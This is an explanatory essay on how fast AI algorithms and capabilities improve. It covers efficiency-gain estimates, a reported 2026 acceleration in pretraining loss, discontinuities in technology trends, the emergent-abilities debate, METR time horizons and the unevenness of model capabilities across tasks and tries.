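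However, the agreement may be partly a coincidence, because *The Price of Progress* measures the price of running a finished model at a given level of performance. It compares only open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divides out the falling price of hardware. A smaller model that matches an older, larger one is cheaper to run even if it took just as much compute to train.

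Estimates outside this cluster go much higher. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of 10-fold progress a year inside AI companies. Aaron Scher has estimated that the compute needed to match an existing model's abilities falls about 60-fold a year, a decline he calls catch-up progress.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
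|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Known improvements to training, compared with an LSTM |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | All changes over time in published language models, including better data |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | Price of running a model of fixed performance |
| Amodei | 4 | An informed guess |
| Rumours that Davidson mentions | 10 | Probably each new flagship model against the previous year's methods |
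| Scher | 60 | Training compute needed to catch up with an existing model |

These differences compound quickly. After five years, 2.1-fold a year gives about 40-fold and 60-fold gives nearly 800 million-fold.

Catch-up rates are high partly because later developers can use every improvement made since the original model, including better post-training, and can also train on the outputs of stronger models. Training on those outputs doesn't help a company trying to build the strongest model. So a catch-up rate may be the right figure for estimating how soon many developers will match today's best model, but it is a poor guide to how fast the best models improve.

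Scale-dependent gains explain some of the remaining differences. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, the efficiency gain is about 3.3-fold. But if the company also used the 2026 methods to train a smaller model with 10²⁵ operations, the 2025 methods might match that model with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain. The larger figure includes a benefit that the company gets only by increasing its compute. This distinction matters for forecasts in which software improves while hardware stays fixed.

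The choice of old method can have an even larger effect. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use more compute each year but no new ideas. Their measured efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs increases with scale. They show no progress when compared with ordinary Transformers, because that advantage stays constant at 2-fold.

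### The drop in pretraining loss in 2026

Most of these estimates cover the years up to 2025, and newer evidence suggests that progress in pretraining has since sped up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reported the pretraining losses (which he calls log-perplexity) of the company's models since GPT-3.5.

OpenAI reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so these losses can't be compared with those in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

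*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these losses, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times faster. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the new one.

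The acceleration is surprising because a scaling law predicts that each year's drop in loss will be smaller than the last if compute grows at a constant rate and the method stays the same. In the Transformer equation above, for example, increasing compute from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations lowers the loss by 0.67, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.54.

This doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times faster, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute. The losses alone don't show how much compute each model used, and without those figures nobody outside the company can calculate a compute-equivalent gain.

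The slow period before 2026 may also explain part of the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and released two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI president Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If so, the company could also use computing capacity that had been unusable for pretraining, and loss would fall steeply for a while even if research had not sped up.

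That explanation fits the timing well and doesn't require a new cause, such as AI systems doing more of the research. But it suggests that the steep rate could be temporary. Pachocki expects the opposite, and thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Data on a few more models and their training compute would help settle the question.

The measurements may also be flawed. Mowshowitz notes that the curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4. Loss is an average per token, so splitting the same text into longer tokens can raise it even if the model predicts the text equally well. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not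 plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence that pretraining still brings gains, a more modest conclusion that doesn't depend on exactly where the curve bends.

### What loss leaves out

Lower loss has usually come with better abilities, but it reflects only part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published the company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's.

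The omitted part can be large. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked for the same effect across open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose about half as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). So roughly half of recent progress in these models may have come from outside pretraining.

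OpenAI's losses show a break in 2026, but neither the Epoch index nor a second capability index shows a matching one. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, which could explain the mismatch, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone tests this hypothesis, the sevenfold acceleration in loss is not evidence that AI capabilities accelerated sevenfold.

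### Comparison with classical problems

Converted to yearly rates, the gains in neural networks are similar in size to those in the classical histories, although the largest is slightly above all of the classical rates listed here:

| Problem | Period | Algorithmic gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming solvers | 2001–2020 | 12% |
| Mixed-integer solvers | 2001–2020 | 22% |
| Median problem family, 1 billion items | Since 1940 | 28% |
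| Language models at 10¹⁶ operations | 2012–2023 | 31% |
| Stockfish 3 to 13 | About 8 years | 54% |
| Image classifiers at AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 72% |
| Grötschel's production-planning model | 1988–2003 | 104% |
| Language models at 1.3 × 10²² operations | 2012–2023 | 109% |

The two rows for language models cover the same inventions. At the larger scale, training efficiency improved about as fast as algorithms for solving Grötschel's planning model, one of the most impressive examples in optimisation. At the smaller scale, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 20-fold, which is close to the gain for the median problem family and less than the 32-fold they attribute to Moore's law over ten years. A university group training small models and a company training the largest ones could therefore reach very different but correct estimates of how much algorithms had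 improved.

The cause is the same as in sorting or factoring, where the advantage of a method with a better exponent grows with the size of the problem. But the classical exponents usually come from proofs, or at least detailed mathematical arguments, and hold for any large input. The exponents for neural networks come from fitting curves to experiments, and nobody has shown that the curves hold at larger scales. There is also no counterpart to the lower bound for sorting, so researchers can't tell how close today's training methods are to the best possible.

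If gw is right about OpenAI, the break of 2026 closely resembles the 1998 release of CPLEX, which became ten times faster when its developers added decades of unused ideas at once. Bixby ran every version of CPLEX on identical machines, so the jump was clearly due to software. But OpenAI's curve reflects better methods, better data and more compute, and only the company has the records needed to separate them.

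## Whether progress is smooth or lumpy

Grace found fairly smooth curves, while Sherry and Thompson found large, infrequent steps. Both findings can be right, because Grace mostly measured totals and Sherry and Thompson followed one problem at a time. Many small or scattered jumps can add up to a smooth curve. A poor choice of measure can also make smooth progress look like a jump.

### Measuring a jump in years

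AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early it arrived:

discontinuity = (new record − last record) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last record

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, was improving by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the earlier trend was exponential, the same calculation uses logarithms.

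The formula subtracts the waiting time, so a step that only makes up for a long pause doesn't count as a jump. For example, the factoring record grew by about 1.8 digits a year from 2009 to 2020, when it reached 250 digits. At that rate, it would have reached about 262 digits by September 2026. The 260-digit record set that month was therefore not a jump, but the 270-digit record set the same month came almost five years early.

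Under the same rule, large steps like Sherry and Thompson's may not count as discontinuities. Suppose someone solves a problem in 1950, someone else finds a method 1,000 times faster in 1970, and a third person improves on that 1,000-fold in 1990. All the progress comes in two huge steps, but neither is a discontinuity. The 1970 step doesn't count because AI Impacts needs at least two earlier points to establish a trend. The 1990 step doesn't count because it matches the trend up to 1970, a factor of 1,000 every 20 years. Sherry and Thompson's families average so few improvements that many of them contain no step that this method could test.

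### The survey of 38 technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) applied the measure to 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to book production. A researcher also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it.

| Size of jump | Number of jumps | Trends with at least one |
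|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| 100 years or more, and robust | 14 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row. The events include the first Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and a high-temperature superconductor. On average, such jumps accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress.

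These rates are too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends where people already suspected jumps. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* more roughly surveyed 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. It gives a guess of about 4 for how many of the 50 would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust jumps, and says even that might be too many.

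Several of the ten events involved a threshold. Early aeroplanes became faster and flew further year by year, but they couldn't compete for the Atlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When two pilots managed it in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, so the record jumped even though aircraft had improved gradually. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that with enough range, the first aeroplane of 1903 would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

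Jumps were also more common in narrow features than in overall performance. Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other trends averaged 0.7. The first telegraph cable was an enormous advance for short messages, but it was so slow that a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Jumps often marked the start of a faster trend. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect fast progress to continue.

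Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. The largest jump in chess ratings was four years. In image recognition, AlexNet could be compared with only two years of earlier competition results. The survey did not include Go, where AlphaGo's lead of four to twelve years may or may not have met the ten-year threshold.

### How averaging hides jumps

Suppose researchers follow 100 problems for 30 years. Each problem has one breakthrough, at a random date, that makes it 1,000 times faster to solve. A graph of progress on any single problem would be flat before and after one huge jump.

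To combine the problems, the researchers average the logarithms of the speedups. A 1,000-fold gain is 3 in base-10 logarithms, so each breakthrough raises the average by 3/100, or 0.03. That corresponds to a 7 percent gain in speed. The expected history is:

| Year | Speedup on one problem (breakthrough in year 17) | Average speedup on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 100 |
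| 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With 3.3 breakthroughs in an average year, the combined speed grows by about 26 percent a year. Most years have between two and five breakthroughs, for a gain of 15 to 41 percent, and only about one year in 30 has none. Even the busiest year would probably put the average only about a year ahead of its trend. This closely resembles Grace's description of gains that vary from year to year but rarely stop.

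The same arithmetic applies to a single program that combines many techniques. A hundred improvements of 7 percent each also multiply to a factor of about 1,000, and Stockfish progresses in roughly this way.

Averaging smooths the curve only if the breakthroughs are independent. If one idea speeds up 20 of the 100 problems at once, the average rises fourfold, equal to six years of progress. Clause learning had a similar effect on satisfiability solvers because it helped with many kinds of formula.

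However, even one general idea can produce smooth progress if its advantage grows with scale, as the number field sieve's did in factoring.

Whether the same history shows a large jump also depends on how the researchers combine the problems. If they average the logarithms of the speedups, there is no large jump. If they average the speedups themselves, the first breakthrough raises the average from 1 to about 11. If they add up running times, starting at one hour per problem, the total falls slowly at first, then the last breakthrough cuts it from 1.1 hours to 0.1, an 11-fold gain.

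### How measures create and hide jumps

Grace (2013) notes that when progress is slowing by one measure, it is always accelerating by some other. If a chess program keeps doubling in speed, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its rating rises roughly in a straight line.

Measuring progress on a linear rather than a logarithmic scale can greatly change the size of a jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half to twice the power of TNT per unit of weight. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times TNT's power. If the earlier trend was exponential, with two doublings in a thousand years, the jump equaled roughly 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate. If the trend was linear, it equaled about 3 million years. AI Impacts, using more detailed data, estimates the jump at about 7,000 years.

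Time limits can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a formula takes 40,000 seconds to solve at the first yearly test, the time halves every year, and each test stops at 3,000 seconds. The first four tests record only failures, and the fifth records a solution in 2,500 seconds. A limit can also hide a real jump, because a new method that cuts the time from a million seconds to 4,000 still fails the test.

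### The dispute over emergent abilities

Pass marks have a similar effect, which led to a long argument about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

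A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had created most of these jumps. Suppose a model must get all ten digits of an answer right. If its loss per digit is L, it gets each digit right with probability e^(−L). Treating the digits as independent, it gets all ten right with probability e^(−10L). If the loss halves with each step up in model size, the scores are:

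| Loss per digit | Chance of getting one digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the score for complete answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, although it has a slight chance of success.

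Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. The jumps disappeared when they counted the wrong tokens in each answer, and with enough test questions even the smaller models scored above chance. They also examined the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks. More than 92 percent appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option most likely.

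Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement. On six tasks, they found that small models' loss fell even while their scores stayed flat. But they considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because it didn't let them predict when the scores would rise. The jump in complete answers also matters to users, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is therefore more relevant to whether such jumps can be predicted than to whether they have consequences.

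*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that some abilities improve sharply once pretraining loss falls below a threshold, even when scored with continuous metrics.

Chance can also make progress look sudden. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some copies that differed only in their random seeds succeeded and others failed, with few in between. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error. As the models grew, the share of successful copies rose gradually. Developers usually train only one model of each size because training is expensive, so they can see a sudden jump when the odds of success have changed only a little.

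In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a likely cause of sudden jumps in language models' skills. They studied models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs for each size. Skills such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at random points in training, and on average earlier in larger models. Each skill appeared when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump recovered most of the skill.

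These sudden changes are compatible with smooth scaling laws, for the same reason as in the example of 100 problems. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on a mixture of 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly, roughly in order from the most common to the rarest, while their total loss fell smoothly. If the frequency of the kth most common skill is proportional to k^−(α+1), then a network that has learned the n most common skills has an excess loss proportional to n^−α, which is a power law, the same kind of curve as a scaling law.

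Real language models fit this picture only partly. Michaud and colleagues found that models suddenly learned to predict some tokens at a certain size, but predictions of most tokens improved at several sizes, perhaps because they require several skills. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) separated such skills in a network learning to add three-digit numbers. They grouped the examples by their loss curves to see when the network learned each digit position. To see when it learned to carry a digit, they also had to split each example's loss by the direction in which the network's parameters were moving.

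Schaeffer and colleagues were right that scoring rules produce many apparent jumps, but some abilities do appear suddenly, as Wei and colleagues claimed. It is unclear how many do. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci note in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) that nobody has tested whether an identifiable mechanism inside the model explains most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued. The best evidence for real jumps also comes from small models and simple tasks, and a jump during one training run may not produce a jump between the finished models the public sees.

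### Why algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates

In many of Grace's domains, algorithms contributed at least half as much to progress as hardware did. This is surprising because a few huge companies make chips, while many small groups invent algorithms.

Robin Hanson's explanation is that faster computers let researchers test more ideas. If so, algorithms that run on a single processor should have improved more slowly once single processors stopped getting much faster. Satisfiability solvers give weak support for this. In Biere and colleagues' tests, the number of formulas solved rose by 143 from the 2001 to the 2008 solvers, but by only 91 from the 2008 to the 2022 solvers. However, progress may have slowed because researchers found the easiest improvements first.

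Another explanation is that people already know better methods, but some of these outperform older ones only at large scale. Running the new method at the old scale can distinguish the two explanations. The method's advantage should stay the same if faster hardware only helped people discover it, but shrink if the method needs scale.

In chess, the gain from modern software was equivalent to about 50 times more compute at 1995 levels and about 800 times more on a modern computer. The Transformer's advantage over older networks shrinks even more than this at small scales. Much of the gain from better algorithms therefore depends on scale, but a substantial part does not, and Hanson's proposal could explain that part.

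Selection probably also explains much of the resemblance. Few people will write the history of a problem whose algorithms barely improve, and people may stop measuring a problem if extremely fast improvement makes it too easy. Sherry and Thompson's broader sample shows no clustering around the hardware rate, since most of the algorithm families in it either barely improved or improved far faster. Grace's estimates for chess and Go are also too noisy to show a close match.

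Better evidence would come from testing old and new methods at old and new scales, in domains chosen before anyone knows the results. Publication dates would also help, because a method that went unused until computers became more powerful supports the second explanation, while one that researchers found soon after the necessary experiments became feasible supports Hanson's. The 1998 release of CPLEX fits neither very well, since its developers could probably have used many of the same ideas years earlier.

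### The domains compared

In the table below, hardware's share is the fraction of total doublings that came from hardware. The jump sizes are rough estimates because few domains have a clean earlier trend. For mixed-integer solvers and language models, each jump is compared with the average rate over the whole period, which includes the jump itself and can make it look much smaller. At 2023 scale, the Transformer was worth about 8 years of average progress, but about 29 years if the average leaves out the Transformer's own contribution. That gain arrived gradually, as training runs grew.

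| Domain | Rate of progress | Hardware's share | Largest jump, in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithms | Median of 6–28% a year, depending on input size | Not included | Often no earlier trend |
| Linear programming | 12% a year from algorithms | 58% | Unclear |
| Mixed-integer programming | 22% a year from algorithms | 43% | About 3.5 (CPLEX, 1998) |
| Satisfiability | 19% less time a year, 2007–2011 | Half or less | Unclear (clause learning, 1996) |
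| Chess | 50 rating points a year | Around half, very uncertain | 4 (2008, partly hardware) |
| Go | One stone a year before AlphaGo | Around half, very uncertain | 4–12 (AlphaGo, 2015) |
| Factoring | 5.5 digits a year to 2010, then 2.3 | Unclear | About 5 (2026) |
| Physical simulation | 74–115% a year from algorithms, in hand-picked cases | 30–41% | No yearly record |
| Weather forecasting | One day per decade | Unclear | Perhaps 7 (hurricanes only) |
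| Image recognition | 72% a year from algorithms | Not included | Under 10 (AlexNet, 2012) |
| Language models | 31–109% a year from algorithms, depending on scale | Not included | About 8 (Transformer, at 2023 scale) |

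## How uneven AI capabilities are

Each history so far follows many programs on one kind of problem. A language model is a single program that people use for thousands of kinds of task, so it can be excellent at one and poor at another. Its capability profile is how well it does on each kind of task.

People call a profile uneven for three different reasons. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of a set of questions correctly:

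- It may be uneven across tasks, always answering the same nine tenths correctly and always failing the rest.
- It may be uneven across tries, answering every question correctly nine times out of ten.
- It may be uneven relative to people, failing questions that people find easy and answering ones that they find hard.

Two models that both score 90 percent can behave very differently. If a user asks each question four times, a model that is uneven only across tasks gets 90 percent of the questions right all four times. A model that is uneven only across tries does so for about 66 percent, since 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66.

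### The consultants' experiment of 2023

The term "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), which describes a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and brief training in how to use it.

One group of consultants worked on 18 tasks related to launching a new product. Those with AI completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced work that graders rated over 40 percent higher than the work of those without it. Another group used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a chief executive on which brand to invest in. In that group, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

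The frontier is the boundary between tasks that AI can and cannot do. It is jagged because tasks that look about equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides. The experiment showed that professionals could misjudge the boundary, but not how jagged it was, because the researchers had picked the second task for being beyond GPT-4's abilities.

These numbers are out of date, since GPT-4 is several generations old, but the term "jagged" is still in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses it to describe AI capabilities, and lists counting objects in an image and reasoning about physical space among the weak spots.

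### Time horizons in different domains

To compare domains, researchers need a common unit of difficulty. METR uses the time a skilled person needs for a task. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates it by testing the model on tasks of many lengths and fitting the curve

ln(odds of success) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β is about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about 65 percent of one-hour tasks and 35 percent of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty, not the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

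METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. The levels are long out of date, but the pattern is still informative:

| Domain | Horizon of the best models, 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
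| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |

In the first two rows, growth rates differed much less than levels. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so if both horizons double every four months, the weaker domain stays just under two years behind. Self-driving was improving far more slowly, with a horizon that doubles every 20 months. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in that time.

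The comparison probably understates how uneven AI capabilities are. A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, and METR excluded benchmarks where this relationship was too weak. In video understanding, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent of questions correctly about clips under two minutes and 67 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of over 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of the model's ability. METR also suspects that people build benchmarks for domains where they expect progress soon.

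Even for software, the time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Estimates of how fast horizons grow seem more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, whereas a systematic error in the completion times could shift the horizons 2.3-fold in either direction.

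Software horizons have since grown much longer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that by November 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

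The same models did badly when success depended on judgement. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

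*Research acceleration* (2026) describes similar contrasts in OpenAI's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs and 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. If 46 percent is roughly comparable with METR's measure, the horizon for that research work is under a tenth of a working week. One likely reason for the short horizon is that real projects, unlike METR's software tasks, are seldom self-contained and seldom have clear criteria for success.

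Progress may also be accelerating more in some areas than in others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine learning problems, but had only about a year of earlier data for that test.

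### Easy questions and research mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Models had reached 94 percent on it by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32 percent by the end of the year.

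Two months later, Google researchers published a test made of questions that are easy for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a family of questions only if at least three of four people had solved its original version, typically in about a minute. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try.

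The best models score about as well on research mathematics as on questions that take most people a minute. The researchers built the exam of easy questions from ones that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the result shows that leading models can still fail easy questions, but not that they often do in everyday use. Without calculators or other tools, people answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly, so the best models were more accurate than a typical person on an exam designed to expose the weaknesses of AI.

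Errors in visual perception caused 73 percent of wrong answers across all 18 models tested. Most involved misjudging positions or directions, or miscounting objects. The share is high partly because 58 percent of the exam's questions include an image, but longer reasoning also helped much less with vision. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the top five models, from low to high reasoning effort raised its consistency score by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 points on visual ones.

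People showed nearly the opposite pattern:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and algorithmic questions | 76% | 98% |
| Visual questions | 84% | 83% |

Kelly and colleagues tested people on a larger set of 315 candidate questions, so only the order within each column is meaningful. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects was easy for people but hard for models.

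The researchers' choice of questions may exaggerate this reversal. A model probably fails at arithmetic or deduction only when the question is fiddly enough to trip people up too, but it may fail at counting even when the picture is simple.

Other tests confirm that AI models' visual abilities are weak and uneven. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), no model led on all 21 visual abilities, and eight models all failed the same 16 percent of items on each of three runs. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53 percent of 8,573 failures on visual intuition tasks to perception and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning.

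### Consistent and occasional failures

*Humanity's First Exam* also measures unevenness across tries. Each family has four versions of a question, which differ in details such as names or layout. A model passes a family only if it answers all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row. The top five models averaged 86 percent on this measure. Three models from OpenAI show how the two kinds of failure can be separated:

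| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right four times in four | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Astra and Sol perform almost identically on a single try, but nearly all of Astra's errors are on questions it fails every time, while many of Sol's are on questions it sometimes gets right. Asking again would therefore help Sol's users but make almost no difference to Astra's. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-try measure came from questions that a model failed on all six of its attempts, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

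Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these questions for lack of ability, because the models gave at least one right answer in nearly every family. This test is lenient, since one right answer on any of the four versions is enough. The researchers did not give people the 16-try version, so the exam can't show whether models are less consistent than people.

Longer tasks show the same mixture. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR runs each task six times, and according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, only about 3 percent of these tasks would have had the same result all six times, instead of two thirds.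 A horizon of two hours therefore mostly reflects differences between tasks that take people about equally long.

Some of these differences are tiny. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, but the models made hardly any errors on the other three versions. The 18 models came from three companies, so the cause was probably not a quirk of one company's training.

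### One number for many benchmarks

All this might suggest that a model's score on one benchmark tells us little about its score on another. In fact, models that do well on one usually do well on the rest. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how far a single number could describe a model. They assumed that its score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

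C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the model scores 50 percent.

The data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The researchers estimated the values of C, D and α that best fitted these scores. Adding the same amount to every C and D does not change the fit, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. They also fixed its α at 1 to set the scale.

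On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, the formula predicts a score of 23 percent for GPT-4 and 88 percent for GPT-5. The overlap between benchmarks lets researchers compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

The formula fit well, explaining an average of 71 percent of the variation between models (an R² of 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. The capability number also predicted METR's time horizons, with an R² of 0.85. It implies a horizon of about three hours for GPT-5, not far from the 2 hours and 17 minutes that METR measured.

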